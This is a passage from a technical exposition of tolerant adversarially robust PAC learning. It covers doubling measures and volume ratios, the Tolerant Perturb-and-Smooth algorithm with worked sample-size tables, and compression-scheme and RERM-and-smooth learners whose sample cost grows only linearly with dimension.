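The factor of 2 for moving the centre is unnecessary in Euclidean space, where a ball has the same volume wherever it is. In a space with edges, moving the centre can reduce ρ substantially. Take images whose d pixel intensities run from 0 to 1, with distance measured by the largest change in any pixel. If z is the all-black image, its smoothing set can only extend upward, so it spans γr in each pixel instead of 2γr. If x has intensity r in every pixel, V(x) spans (2+γ)r in each pixel, and ρ falls from (γ/(1+γ))^d to (γ/(2+γ))^d. With γ = 0.1, the ratio per pixel falls from 1/11 to 1/21, nearly a factor of 2. One remedy is to let the vote include intensities below 0 and above 1, if the base classifier accepts them.

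### Lists of features, and trees

When inputs are discrete, "volume" means the number of points. Suppose an input records which of n words an email contains, and the distance between two emails is the number of these words that appear in only one of them. The space of all such records is called the Hamming cube. Let r = 1 and γ = 1, so the adversary may add or remove one word and the vote at z runs over z and its n neighbours.

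With n = 10, a smoothing set has 11 points. The reference set contains every point within two changes of x, which is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 points. So ρ = 11/56, or about 0.2, and the lemma allows h fewer than 5.5 errors on the reference set, which means at most five. Even if all five fall within one vote, the six correct labels win.

With n = 1,000, a smoothing set has 1,001 points and the reference set has 500,501, so ρ is about 0.002. Errors may make up only 0.1% of the reference set, but that is still 500 points. In Euclidean space with 1,000 dimensions and the same tolerance, ρ would be 2^(−1000). It is much larger in the Hamming cube because points within radius 1 or 2 of a center differ from it in at most two coordinates.

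The advantage disappears at larger radii. With r = 100, n = 1,000 and γ = 1, ρ is about 10^(−76). When the radius doubles from 250 to 500, the number of points in a ball grows by a factor of more than 2^187. The doubling constant C must be at least as large as the growth factor for every doubling of the radius, so it exceeds 2^187 for the counting measure. Using C to bound ρ at r = 1, where k = 2, would give a value below 2^(−374) instead of 0.002.

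Trees are worse, because no constant covers all radii. In an infinite tree where every vertex has three neighbours, a ball of radius R contains 3·2^R − 2 vertices: 4 for R = 1, 10 for R = 2, and so on. With γ = 1, the smoothing ball has radius r and the reference ball has radius 2r, which gives these ratios:

| Radius r | Vertices in W | Vertices in V | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 46 | 0.22 |
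| 5 | 94 | 3,070 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3,070 | 3,145,726 | 0.001 |

In the plane, ρ would be 1/4 in every row. In the tree, it roughly halves each time r increases by 1. Changing the measure would not fix this because, as Soria and Tradacete note, the tree is complete but not doubling, so it has no doubling measure.

### One radius or every radius

The tree still has a positive ρ at any fixed radius r. The lemma uses only one radius at a time, so doubling is a stronger condition than it requires.

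Ashtiani and colleagues used this in 2025. Their main theorem for the realizable case makes the same two assumptions as the lemma, with the share ρ written as 3η for some fixed η between 0 and 1/3. It doesn't mention doubling. A value of η = 0.0003 is small enough for the tree with r = 10 and γ = 1. The shares must be computed under uniform distributions on the sets, so that drawing a point from V(x) and keeping it only if it lands in W(z) is the same as drawing from W(z). A single measure on the whole space guarantees this.

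The 2023 paper needed doubling because, under its definition of tolerant learning in a metric space, the number of examples may depend on γ but not on r. Such a bound requires a ρ that holds at every radius, which doubling provides. A user who has already chosen r only needs to check that radius.

An example on the line shows how different the two requirements are. Soria and Tradacete, for another purpose, replace the usual distance t between two points with t/(1+t). Points close together stay about as far apart as before, but no two points are more than 1 apart. With γ = 0.1, ρ is 0.08 at r = 0.1, close to the usual 1/11, but only about 0.001 at r = 0.9. From about r = 0.91 onward, the reference ball is the entire line, which has infinite length, and ρ is zero. This distance is not doubling, yet smoothing works almost as well as usual against a weak adversary.

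The fixed-radius condition can also fail, because the same ρ must work for every x. If a network has some hubs with a thousand neighbours, others with a million, and so on without limit, and the neighbours themselves have few links, then the counting measure gives ρ = 0 even at r = 1. This is because a vote at such a neighbour covers only a few vertices, while the reference set around the hub contains all the hub's other neighbours.

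A different measure can help when there is a single hub. For example, suppose a hub is linked to 100 outer vertices that have no other links. With r = 1 and γ = 1, the reference set is all 101 vertices, and the vote at an outer vertex includes only that vertex and the hub. If all vertices count equally, ρ is 2/101 and the lemma allows no errors, because a single error can produce a tie. If the hub counts as 10 vertices, the vote at an outer vertex has weight 11 out of a total of 110, so ρ rises to 0.1 and h may be wrong on up to five outer vertices. Soria and Tradacete prove that the same weight also lowers the doubling constant from 101 to 11, the smallest value any measure can achieve on this network.

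### Infinite dimensions and low-dimensional data

No measure makes balls grow slowly enough in infinite-dimensional Euclidean space. From x, an adversary can move a distance r in infinitely many perpendicular directions, reaching points that are all about 1.41r apart. If γ is below 0.7, the smoothing balls around these points don't overlap, and they all lie inside V(x). Since V(x) has finite mass, infinitely many disjoint balls cannot each contain a positive share ρ of it. This argument works at any radius, so fixing a single r doesn't help.

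Real data may occupy only a small part of a high-dimensional space. According to *Local Doubling Dimension of Point Sets* (2014), points sampled from a k-dimensional subspace have doubling dimension k, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) builds a theory of learning on the premise that the intrinsic dimension of data is often much lower than the number of coordinates, and gives an efficient procedure for estimating it. Computing the doubling dimension exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected, but it can be estimated efficiently to within a constant factor. Har-Peled and Mendel thought it arguable that data with low intrinsic dimension occurs in practice, but wrote that convincing support was still missing.

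Low-dimensional data does not by itself improve ρ, because the sets U, V and W describe where the adversary can move an input and where the vote is taken, and neither depends on where the data lies. An adversary who may change every pixel independently can move an image off the surface on which natural images lie, so the smoothing set has to be a ball in the full space. For images with 3,072 coordinates and γ = 1, ρ is then about 10^(−925).

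If the adversary has to stay on the surface, the surface itself can serve as the metric space. Rotating the photographed object might be an attack that stays on the surface. For a flat ten-dimensional surface and the same γ, ρ is 1/1,024. The defender then has to know the surface well enough to run a vote on it.

When data lies near a surface but not exactly on it, the dimension that determines how fast a ball grows depends on the ball's radius. In a long strip of the plane that is 0.01 high, doubling the radius from 1 to 2 roughly doubles the area of strip inside the ball, as on a line. Doubling it from 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle of the strip quadruples the area, as in the plane. A low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't help against perturbations much smaller than the thickness of the data.

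### Drawing points from the measure

A smoothed classifier has to draw random points from W(z), and the existence of a doubling measure does not by itself provide a way to do so. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore assume a sampling oracle, a procedure that takes a set and returns a random point from it, distributed according to μ. Sampling is easy for the usual distances between lists of numbers. When the distance is the largest change in any coordinate, one can perturb each coordinate independently and uniformly. In the Hamming cube with r = γ = 1, one can pick one of the n + 1 candidates at random.

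For a distance defined through a network's internal features, a ball can be a complicated set of images with no obvious way to sample from it. One could sample from a larger, simpler set and discard the points outside the ball, but if the larger set is V(x), this requires about 1/ρ draws per useful point, which is 26 billion in ten dimensions with γ = 0.1. The general theorem therefore covers many distances for which nobody has a practical sampler. Some tolerant learners avoid sampling by rounding inputs to a discrete set of points, which requires a cover of the space but no measure.

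Har-Peled and Mendel construct a doubling measure on a finite set of n points in time about n log n times a factor exponential in the doubling dimension. They arrange the points in a tree of finer and finer groups and pass mass down from the root, much as in the proof with nested cells. Once every point has a weight, sampling a point from a ball is straightforward.

A measure obtained this way can be very uneven. One example splits the interval from 0 to 1 into thirds, gives the middle third 98% of the mass and each outer third 1%, and repeats this within every third indefinitely. The resulting measure is doubling, but after five rounds 90% of the mass lies in 0.4% of the length. *Hausdorff dimension and doubling measures on metric spaces* (Wu, 1998) proved that every compact doubling space has a doubling measure whose entire mass lies on a set of dimension as close to zero as desired. Käenmäki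 and colleagues strengthened this result to a stricter notion of dimension.

The lemma holds for such a measure as long as the vote uses it too. But "nearly all of V(x)" then refers to the measure's mass, so h could satisfy the premise while being wrong on almost the entire length of V(x). Training would miss the same errors, because the random points drawn around each example would almost never land in most of the ball. For a learning algorithm, a familiar measure with a slightly larger doubling constant can be better.

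## How does perturbing the data and then smoothing produce a robust learner?

The stability lemma requires a base classifier that, for most examples x, is right on nearly all of V(x). In 2023, Ashtiani and colleagues showed that an ordinary learner produces such a classifier if each training example is first moved to a random point in its reference ball. They named the resulting algorithm Tolerant Perturb-and-Smooth, or TPaS.

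### The algorithm

TPaS takes a radius r, a tolerance γ, training examples (x₁, y₁), ..., (xₘ, yₘ), an ordinary learner for the class H, and a procedure that draws random points from a ball. It runs as follows:

1. For each example (xᵢ, yᵢ), draw a random point xᵢ′ from V(xᵢ), the ball of radius (1+γ)r around xᵢ.
2. Put (xᵢ′, yᵢ) into a new training set S′, keeping the old label.
3. Run the ordinary learner once on S′, and call its output h.
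4. Output the smoothed classifier h̄, which gives x the majority label of h over W(x), the ball of radius γr.

The learner trains on S′ instead of the original set, and the two sets are the same size. Unlike RERM, it doesn't have to search for the worst perturbation of each example. Any method that learns H in the ordinary sense works. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues point out in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) that this approach needs only random samples from the perturbation sets. Montasser's learner, which needs no tolerance, has to run RERM many times.

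### Why the output is robust

The guarantee holds in the tolerantly realizable setting, where some hypothesis h* in H has zero robust loss on V. The user picks a target robust loss ε and a failure probability δ.

Let P be the distribution of the examples. If we draw (x, y) from P and then a random z from V(x), we get a labelled point (z, y). Let P′ be the distribution of such points. TPaS draws one new point per example, so S′ consists of m independent draws from P′. Drawing ten points per example would make the set larger, but points from the same ball would not be independent, so the ordinary PAC guarantee would not apply directly.

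Random perturbation almost never moves a point to where its label is wrong, because h* is assumed to give label y to all of V(x) for almost every example (x, y). So h* has zero error on P′, which makes P′ realizable in the ordinary sense. Given enough examples, the learner returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier h whose error on P′ is at most a small ε₀.

Now let Σ(x) be the share of V(x) on which h is wrong. The error of h on P′ is the average of Σ(x) over the examples, so

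average of Σ(x) ≤ ε₀.

This average limits how many examples can have a large Σ(x), though it does not determine Σ(x) for any particular x. For any cutoff λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives Σ(x) ≤ λ for all but at most a share ε₀/λ of the examples. If Σ(x) exceeded λ for a larger share, those examples alone would push the average above ε₀.

The stability lemma does the rest. Set λ = ρ/3, where ρ is the volume ratio or a lower bound on it. Wherever Σ(x) ≤ λ, h is wrong on at most a third of W(z) for every z in U(x), so h̄ gives label y to all of U(x). Hence

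robust loss of h̄ on U ≤ ε₀/λ,

and choosing ε₀ = λε brings this down to ε.

In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues offered another way to think about tolerance, borrowed from the smoothed analysis of algorithms. In this view, a weaker adversary picks z in U(x), but z then moves to a random point of W(z). On every example with Σ(x) ≤ λ, the base classifier h withstands this adversary with probability at least two thirds, whichever z the adversary picks. The majority vote of h over W(z) therefore always withstands the original adversary on these examples.

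### How many examples it takes

The best ordinary learners reach error ε₀ with O((v + log(1/δ))/ε₀) examples, where v is the VC dimension of H. TPaS needs ε₀ = λε, and for balls in a space of doubling dimension d, λ is (1/3)·(1+1/γ)^(−ζd). Substituting gives the sample bound of Ashtiani and colleagues:

m = O( (v + log(1/δ))/ε · (1+1/γ)^(ζd) ).

The fraction is what ordinary learning to error ε would require. Robustness multiplies it by the other factor, which grows exponentially with d. The radius r does not appear in either factor.

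In Euclidean space, ζ = 1, so the extra factor is exactly 1/ρ. In other spaces, ζ comes from the simplified bound on ρ in the previous section, which assumes that γ is at most 1. This limit can be raised, but ζ grows with it and is about four times as large when the limit is 10.

The bound also depends on which ordinary learner TPaS uses. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) states the classical guarantee for ERM as O((v·log(1/ε₀) + log(1/δ))/ε₀). The extra factor of log(1/ε₀) is usually minor, but here ε₀ is exponentially small in d, so the logarithm grows in proportion to d and the ERM guarantee gains another factor of roughly d.

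*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed the logarithm with a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proved that a much simpler learner is enough, one that splits the data into three equal blocks, runs ERM on each, and takes the majority of the three answers. The resulting classifier may lie outside H, but TPaS can still use it because the stability lemma holds for any base classifier. This vote is over three classifiers at a single point, and TPaS then adds its own vote over nearby points. The proof has a constant of ten million, so the older ERM bound is better for concrete numbers.

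Suppose the target robust loss is ε = 0.05. In the plane with γ = 1, ρ is 1/4, so λ is 1/12 and the base learner must reach error 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. In ten dimensions with the same γ, ρ is 1/1,024, λ is 1/3,072, and the base error must be about 0.000016.

The table converts these errors into sample sizes for a class with v = 10 and δ = 0.01. The third column uses an explicit ERM bound from Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, and the last uses a lower bound, quoted by Hanneke, that applies to every learner.

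| Setting | Base error needed | Examples that suffice for ERM | Fewest that any learner could guarantee it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, no adversary | 0.05 | 9,300 | 88 |
| d = 2, γ = 1 | 0.0042 | 160,000 | 1,100 |
| d = 2, γ = 0.1 | 0.00014 | 6.8 million | 33,000 |
| d = 10, γ = 1 | 0.000016 | 68 million | 280,000 |
| d = 10, γ = 0.1 | 6 in 10^13 | 4 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^12 |

An optimal learner's requirement lies somewhere between the last two columns, which is a wide range. In the last row, even the lower figures are too large to be practical. Ashtiani and colleagues write that the algorithm cannot be used on high-dimensional Euclidean data. They and others have found tolerant learners whose requirements grow far more slowly with d.

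TPaS may do better on a particular problem than the table indicates. The lower bound is for the distribution that is hardest for the learner, but P′ has additional structure because the perturbation spreads each example over a ball. The proof treats the learner as a black box and does not use this structure.

Markov's inequality is also pessimistic for many patterns of error. In the plane with γ = 1, the base error must be 0.0042. If h is wrong on all of V(x) for 0.42% of the examples and right everywhere else, the robust loss of h̄ is at most 0.42%, well below the 5% target. If h is wrong on 8% of every V(x), its error is about twenty times the proof's limit, but every smoothed label is still correct because 8% is less than 1/12. Errors do the most damage when each bad ball contains just enough of them to flip one majority vote. In the plane, that takes 1/8 of V(x), so an average error of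 0.0042 can spoil at most 3.3% of the examples. The proof's bound is 5% rather than 3.3% because it uses the stricter limit ρ/3 instead of ρ/2.

### What goes wrong without tolerance

The two-point example from the first section shows why the method needs γ > 0. One point is at −1 with label 1, and the other is at 1 with label 0. The adversary can move either point by any distance less than 1, so only the threshold t = 0 is robust.

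Without tolerance, V(x) equals U(x), so the perturbed examples spread over the open intervals from −2 to 0 and from 0 to 2. With 1,000 examples, the nearest one on either side of 0 is typically about 0.004 away, and an ordinary learner may return any threshold in the gap between these two points. If it returns t = 0.002, its error on the perturbed data is only 0.0005. The adversary then moves the point at 1 to 0.001, where the classifier outputs 1, and the robust loss is 1/2. More data narrows the gap and drives the ordinary error towards zero, but the robust loss stays at 1/2.

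Smoothing doesn't help, because a vote over a symmetric window doesn't move a threshold. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues prove that in any dimension, smoothing a linear classifier with Gaussian noise leaves it unchanged.

Ashtiani and colleagues argue that the learner can return exactly 0 only if a perturbed point lands there. That is slightly too strong, since a learner that defaults to round numbers would return 0 without such a point, though only by luck. If the two data points are instead at s − 1 and s + 1, with s drawn at random from an interval, any rule that uses only the perturbed points will miss s with probability 1.

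Tolerance only raises the benchmark to 1/2 on this distribution and does not make TPaS succeed. It helps when the data points are at −1.5 and 1.5, with r = 1 and γ = 0.2. The perturbed points with label 0 then range from 0.3 to 2.7, while the adversary can move the point at 1.5 only as far as 0.5. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 misclassifies some perturbed points but is still robust.

The learner can end up with t above 0.5 only if no perturbed point with label 0 has landed between 0.3 and 0.5. Each perturbed point with label 0 lands there with probability 0.2/2.4 = 1/12, so after 53 of them the chance that none has landed there is below 1%. The same holds on the left. About a hundred examples are therefore enough here, whereas no number was enough in the original example. Any error the adversary can exploit now forces an error on an interval of positive length, and random points eventually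 land in any such interval.

### Why the training noise must reach farther than the adversary

TPaS perturbs the training data within radius (1+γ)r but takes the majority vote within radius γr. When γ = 0.1, the perturbation radius is eleven times the voting radius.

In the example with data at ±1.5, suppose the training noise reaches only as far as the adversary. The perturbed points with label 0 then range from 0.5 to 2.5. A learner that sets its threshold at the smallest of them always ends up just above 0.5, and the adversary can move the right-hand point into the gap between 0.5 and the threshold. The robust loss is 1/2 again, although the distribution satisfies the tolerant assumption. The votes near the edge of U(x) depend on labels beyond that edge, so the training data has to cover that region too.

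In practice, people usually use the same noise for training and for the vote. Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of the same variance as in the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that competitive certified accuracy still typically relies on training with noise. Ashtiani and colleagues regard their theorem as the first PAC guarantee for the general method of training on noisy data and then smoothing, but it covers a version with uniform noise on balls and two different radii.

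Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, studied the noise levels used in training and in smoothing separately. They measured the smoothed classifier's error on unaltered inputs and assumed that training finds the best possible classifier for the noisy data. They proved that any amount of training noise reduces the smoothed classifier's accuracy for some distributions in which the regions with label 1 lie far apart, but that the right amount improves it for some distributions in which those regions lie close together. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST suggest that training noise helps on real images. Choosing the two noise levels separately gave better results than matching them.

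Pal and Sulam's negative result is compatible with the guarantee for TPaS because they do not assume a gap between the classes. Without a gap, noise can carry points across the boundary with their old labels, and the classifier learns shrunken regions. Under the tolerant assumption, h* is correct on all of V(x), so when a point is perturbed, its label always agrees with h*.

### Where the proof needs a perfect competitor

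The realizable assumption enters the proof only through the claim that h* makes no errors on P′. Suppose instead that the best hypothesis in H has a robust loss of 0.01 on V. Its error on the perturbed data is then at most 0.01, and an agnostic learner can get within ε₀ of that. Markov's inequality now gives

robust loss of h̄ on U ≤ (0.01 + ε₀)/λ.

In two dimensions with γ = 1, 1/λ is 12, so the bound is 12 × 0.01 + ε = 0.12 + ε. In ten dimensions, 1/λ is 3,072 and the bound exceeds 1. The agnostic goal is 0.01 + ε in both cases.

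A cleverer proof would not close this gap, because the algorithm itself can fail. Take widely spaced data points in the plane, with r = 1 and γ = 1, and a class of only two hypotheses:

- h₁ is wrong on all of V(x) for 1% of the examples and right on all of V(x) for the rest.
- h₂ is wrong on 13% of V(x) for 7% of the examples and right on all of V(x) for the rest. Around each bad example, its errors all lie inside one smoothing disc.

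The error on the perturbed data is 0.0100 for h₁ and 0.0091 for h₂, so with enough data the ordinary learner picks h₂. A smoothing disc has a quarter of the area of V(x), so the errors of h₂ fill 52% of the disc that contains them and form the majority at its centre. The smoothed version of h₂ therefore has a robust loss of 7%, while the best robust loss on V within the class is 1%. The learner minimizes the average error over V(x), which can be the same for a few examples misclassified throughout V(x) as for many examples with one vulnerable spot each. If some classifier in the class has zero robust loss, the problem disappears, because the learner can make the average low enough to rule out both cases.

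Without the assumption, the ordinary learning step also needs more examples. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, agnostic learning to within ε₀ takes on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε₀² examples. With ε₀ = λε, the factor 1/λ becomes 1/λ², which in ten dimensions with γ = 1 is an increase from 3,072 to about 9.4 million. The 2023 paper therefore uses a different algorithm for the agnostic setting, one that keeps the final vote over W(x) but replaces the single call to an ordinary learner.

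## Can the exponential cost in dimension be avoided?

The exponential dependence on dimension can be avoided, at least in the number of examples. TPaS needs many examples because it has to bring the base classifier's error down to ρε/3, and an ordinary learner's error falls only in proportion to 1/m. In the tolerantly realizable setting, some hypothesis gives label yᵢ to all of V(xᵢ) for every training example, so each example supplies a label for every point of a ball, but TPaS trains on only one of those points.

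Two other learners use the whole ball. Ashtiani and colleagues published a compression scheme in the 2023 paper that introduced TPaS, and in 2025 they published a much simpler learner called RERM-and-smooth. In both, the sample size depends on the volume ratio ρ only through log(1/ρ). In Euclidean space this logarithm is d·log(1+1/γ), which grows linearly with d.

### Rebuilding a classifier from a few examples

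A sample compression scheme selects a few of the training examples and builds a classifier from those examples alone. The scheme works if that classifier makes no errors on the full training sample.

Thresholds on a line have a compression scheme of size 2. Given any sample that some threshold labels correctly, the scheme keeps the rightmost example labeled 1 and the leftmost example labeled 0, and puts the threshold halfway between them. This threshold labels every example correctly, including the discarded ones. It is also as robust as the sample permits. If some threshold withstands shifts of size r on the whole sample, the two kept points are more than 2r apart, so the halfway threshold withstands those shifts too.

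A classifier that a scheme can rebuild from few examples will probably do well on new data, because the discarded examples act as a test set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that this classical argument also holds for robust loss. Fix the positions of the K examples to keep. The rebuilt classifier depends only on those K, so the other m − K examples are fresh data. If its robust loss exceeds ε, the chance that it makes no robust error on any of them is at most (1 − ε)^(m−K). There are m^K ways to choose K positions in order, so the chance that any choice produces a misleading classifier is at most m^K · (1 − ε)^(m−K). Making this at most δ gives the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

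robust loss ≤ (K·ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − K).

For thresholds with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1.8%. The argument requires only that each example counts as either a success or a failure. For robust loss, a success means that the classifier classifies every point in U(x) correctly.

Ashtiani and colleagues adapted the definition to tolerance. A tolerant compression scheme must work on every sample for which some hypothesis in H has zero robust loss on V. The rebuilt classifier needs zero robust loss only on the smaller sets U, and it may lie outside H. The bound above applies unchanged, so it remains to find a scheme with a small K.

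### Boosting over the inflated sample

The scheme replaces each training example with its ball V(xᵢ) and gives every point in the ball the label yᵢ. Balls may overlap, but overlapping balls always have the same label, because some hypothesis labels every point in every ball correctly. A classifier's error on this inflated sample is the probability that it mislabels a random point from a randomly chosen one of the m balls.

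The scheme now looks for a classifier g whose error on the inflated sample is at most β/m, where β is the fraction of V(x) on which Property 1 allows errors. In Euclidean space the paper uses β = ρ/3. Each ball carries 1/m of the total weight, so even if all of g's errors fall in one ball, they cover at most a fraction β of it. By Property 1, the smoothed version of g then labels all of U(xᵢ) correctly for every training example xᵢ.

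The target β/m is tiny, and the scheme reaches it by boosting. A boosting algorithm builds a majority vote out of hypotheses that are only somewhat better than guessing. In each round it puts more weight on the points that earlier hypotheses tended to get wrong, and then finds a new hypothesis that does tolerably well under the new weights. The scheme asks each new hypothesis for an error of at most 1/3, which is 1/6 better than a coin toss. After T rounds, the boosting method in the paper guarantees that the majority vote has an error of at most e^(−T/18), so the error bound halves about every 12.5 rounds. Setting it equal to β/(2m) gives

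T = 18·ln(2m/β).

The extra factor of 2 comes from running boosting on a finite list of points instead of the infinite inflated sample. The list must be dense enough that the error of any such vote on the list is within β/(2m) of its error on the inflated sample.

The number of rounds therefore grows linearly with the dimension d, even though the target β is exponentially small in d. In Euclidean space, ln(1/β) is ln 3 + d·ln(1+1/γ), so each added dimension requires 18·ln(1+1/γ) more rounds, or about 12.5 for γ = 1 and 43 for γ = 0.1. With 10,000 examples and γ = 1, the scheme needs 323 rounds in ten dimensions and 448 in twenty, whereas the sample bound for TPaS grows by a factor of 1,024 over the same range.

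Boosting can reduce the error to β/m without new data because all the labels on the inflated sample are already known. It reaches this accuracy only on the training balls. The compression bound covers the step from training examples to future examples, which has to be accurate only to within ε. TPaS, by contrast, requires its learner to reach error ρε/3 on the unknown distribution.

### How few examples describe the vote

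The scheme must still describe each of the T hypotheses with a small number of original examples. For any weighting of the points on the list, VC theory provides a set of order v points such that every hypothesis in H that is right on this set has a weighted error of at most 1/3. These points lie inside the balls and are usually not training examples, so the scheme can't store them. But each one lies in some V(xⱼ), so the scheme stores (xⱼ, yⱼ) instead.

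The decoder recovers the hypothesis by running RERM for V on the stored examples. The resulting hypothesis is correct on all of each stored ball, so it is also correct on the original set of points and has the required error. Montasser and colleagues used this technique in 2019 for robust learning without tolerance.

The scheme therefore keeps T groups of order v examples each. The decoder runs RERM on every group, takes the majority vote of the T resulting hypotheses, and smooths that vote over W(x). The compression size K is of order v·ln(m/β), and the compression bound turns this into the sample size

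m = Õ( (v·ζd·ln(1+1/γ) + ln(1/δ)) / ε ).

The notation Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and ζ is the constant from the doubling condition, equal to 1 in Euclidean space.

Without the final smoothing, the vote over hypotheses would have to be right at every point of every U(xᵢ), and the scheme would need many more examples. Montasser and colleagues met this requirement by grouping points that get the same label as each other from every candidate hypothesis, and boosting until the vote was right on every group. The number of groups depends on the dual VC dimension v*, the size of the largest set of hypotheses on which the points produce every possible pattern of labels. For some classes v* is as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, or 2,047 when v = 10. The compression size in their scheme was of order v·v*, so the bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with v. Smoothing corrects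 errors wherever they fall, provided their share is small, so the grouping is unnecessary and v* disappears from the bound.

They also considered adversaries with at most k perturbations of each x. Boosting then has to classify at most mk points correctly, and the compression size is of order v·log(mk). In the tolerant scheme, 1/β takes the place of k, so the compression size for an infinite ball is about the same as for a finite set of 1/β points. This works because errors too small to change a vote don't matter.

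The scheme reduces the number of examples needed, but not the computation. The finite list may need more than m²/β² points. With 10,000 examples, d = 10 and γ = 1, that is already about 10^15, and the number grows exponentially with d. The list doesn't count towards the compression size, because the decoder never uses it, but anyone who ran the scheme as described would have to process it.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

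In the agnostic setting, every hypothesis in H may make robust errors on some training examples. Ashtiani and colleagues handle this by adapting a reduction from the 2019 paper. The learner first finds the largest subsample S′ on which some hypothesis has zero robust loss on V. To do this, it runs RERM once on the whole sample and discards the examples on which the resulting hypothesis makes a robust error.

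This step avoids the failure described in the previous section. There, TPaS chose h₂, which had a vulnerable spot in 7% of the balls, over h₁, which was wrong throughout 1% of them. RERM counts the balls that contain an error, so it chooses h₁ and discards only about 1% of the sample.

The learner then boosts a second time, over the examples in S′. For any weighting of S′, there are M examples from which the realizable tolerant learner produces a classifier whose weighted robust loss on U is at most 1/3. M is the number of examples that this learner needs for ε = δ = 1/3, which is v·ln(1/β) up to logarithmic factors. After each round, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each example x that the new classifier labeled correctly on all of U(x) by e^(−1/4), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. After 1 + 48·ln|S′| rounds (about 443 when S′ has 10,000 examples), for every example x in S′,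 more than half of the classifiers are correct on all of U(x), so their majority vote is too.

On the full training sample, the final classifier therefore makes no more robust errors on U than the best hypothesis in H makes on V. It depends on only M·T examples, where T is now the number of rounds in the second boosting. A compression bound again carries the result over to new data. Because the training loss is no longer zero, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, and ε² replaces ε in the denominator:

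m = Õ( (v·ζd·ln(1+1/γ) + ln(1/δ)) / ε² ).

The learner's output is complicated. If the compression scheme supplies the classifiers, the output is a majority vote over hundreds of them, each itself a smoothed majority vote over hypotheses.

### RERM-and-smooth

The 2025 learner dispenses with both boosting and compression. In the realizable setting it has two steps:

1. Run RERM once on the training sample, with V as the perturbation set, and call the result ĥ.
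2. Smooth ĥ over W(x) and output the result.

An example in the style of Montasser and colleagues shows that the first step alone can fail badly. Take 1,000 widely separated balls, all equally likely and all with label 0. For every subset of the balls, let H contain a hypothesis that outputs 1 at a single point near the centre of each ball in the subset, and 0 everywhere else. Choose these points so that no two hypotheses share one. Then H has VC dimension 1, because labelling two points in all four ways would require two different hypotheses that output 1 at the same point. After 100 examples, at least 900 balls remain unseen. The hypothesis that is wrong at one point in each unseen ball, and nowhere else, makes no robust errors on the training sample. RERM may therefore return it, although its robust loss is at least 90%.

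Smoothing removes all of these errors, because single points have no volume. If each hypothesis is instead wrong on regions large enough to change a vote, each region fills at least ρ/2 of its ball, so at most 2/ρ regions fit into one ball without overlapping. If the smoothed classifiers can produce every pattern of robust losses on N balls, then at least 2^(N−1) of them fail on each ball, so 2^(N−1) ≤ 2/ρ. For γ = 1 in d dimensions, 2/ρ is 2^(d+1), so N is at most d + 2. Before smoothing, the class could fail in every possible pattern on 1,000 balls, whereas now that number grows at most linearly with d.

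The general theorem extends this count to classes whose error regions overlap. Its assumptions are those of the stability lemma, with the share ρ written as 3η. The conclusion is that RERM-and-smooth reaches robust loss ε in the tolerantly realizable setting with

m = Õ( (v·log(v/η) + log(1/δ)) / ε )

examples.

### A finite net that catches every harmful error

By the contrapositive of the stability lemma, if the smoothed version of a hypothesis h is wrong anywhere in U(x), then h is wrong on at least a 3η/2 fraction of V(x), which is more than η.

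Next, choose a finite set C(x) inside each V(x) such that whenever a hypothesis in H gives the same label to at least a share η of V(x), it also gives that label to at least one point of C(x). In particular, C(x) contains a point from every error region of this size. Such a set is called an η-net. VC theory guarantees that one exists, even if H is infinite, because enough random points from V(x) form an η-net with positive probability. Ashtiani and colleagues give its size as O(v/η). The standard bound for general classes has an extra factor of log(1/η), but this barely matters because the result depends only on the logarithm of the size.

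If the smoothed classifier is wrong anywhere in U(x), then h is wrong at some point of C(x). Since C(x) lies inside V(x), it follows for every example and every h in H that

robust loss of h̄ on U ≤ robust loss of h on C ≤ robust loss of h on V.

The net replaces an infinite ball with at most k points, and this makes robust loss learnable. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v can label n points in at most (en/v)^v ways. The nets of N examples contain at most Nk points in all, and the labels of those points determine the robust losses on C. Producing all 2^N patterns of losses therefore requires

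2^N ≤ (eNk/v)^v,

which limits N to the order of v·log k. This is a bound on the VC dimension of the robust loss class, and the paper takes it from Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. For v = 10, ten dimensions and γ = 1, a net of about 1.2 million points is enough, and N is at most 263. Doubling the size of the net raises this limit by only about 10.

The rest is ordinary learning theory. In the tolerantly realizable setting, ĥ makes no robust errors on V over the training sample, so it makes none on C either. A hypothesis without training errors generalizes when its loss class has finite VC dimension, so with enough examples its robust loss on C is at most ε. By the chain of inequalities, the smoothed classifier's robust loss on U is then at most ε as well. For Euclidean balls, η = ρ/3, and the sample size becomes

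m = Õ( (v·(log v + d·log(1+1/γ)) + log(1/δ)) / ε ).

The learner doesn't build or use the net. It runs RERM on the full sets V(xᵢ), and a hypothesis that is correct on all of V(xᵢ) is correct on every net inside it. The proof doesn't bound the robust loss of ĥ on V, which may stay close to 1, as in the example with 1,000 balls.

The factor 3 in the assumption gives the vote a clear margin. If ĥ is correct on all of C(x), its errors fill less than η of V(x), so the correct label wins by more than two to one at every point of U(x).

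### Does the agnostic version need the net?

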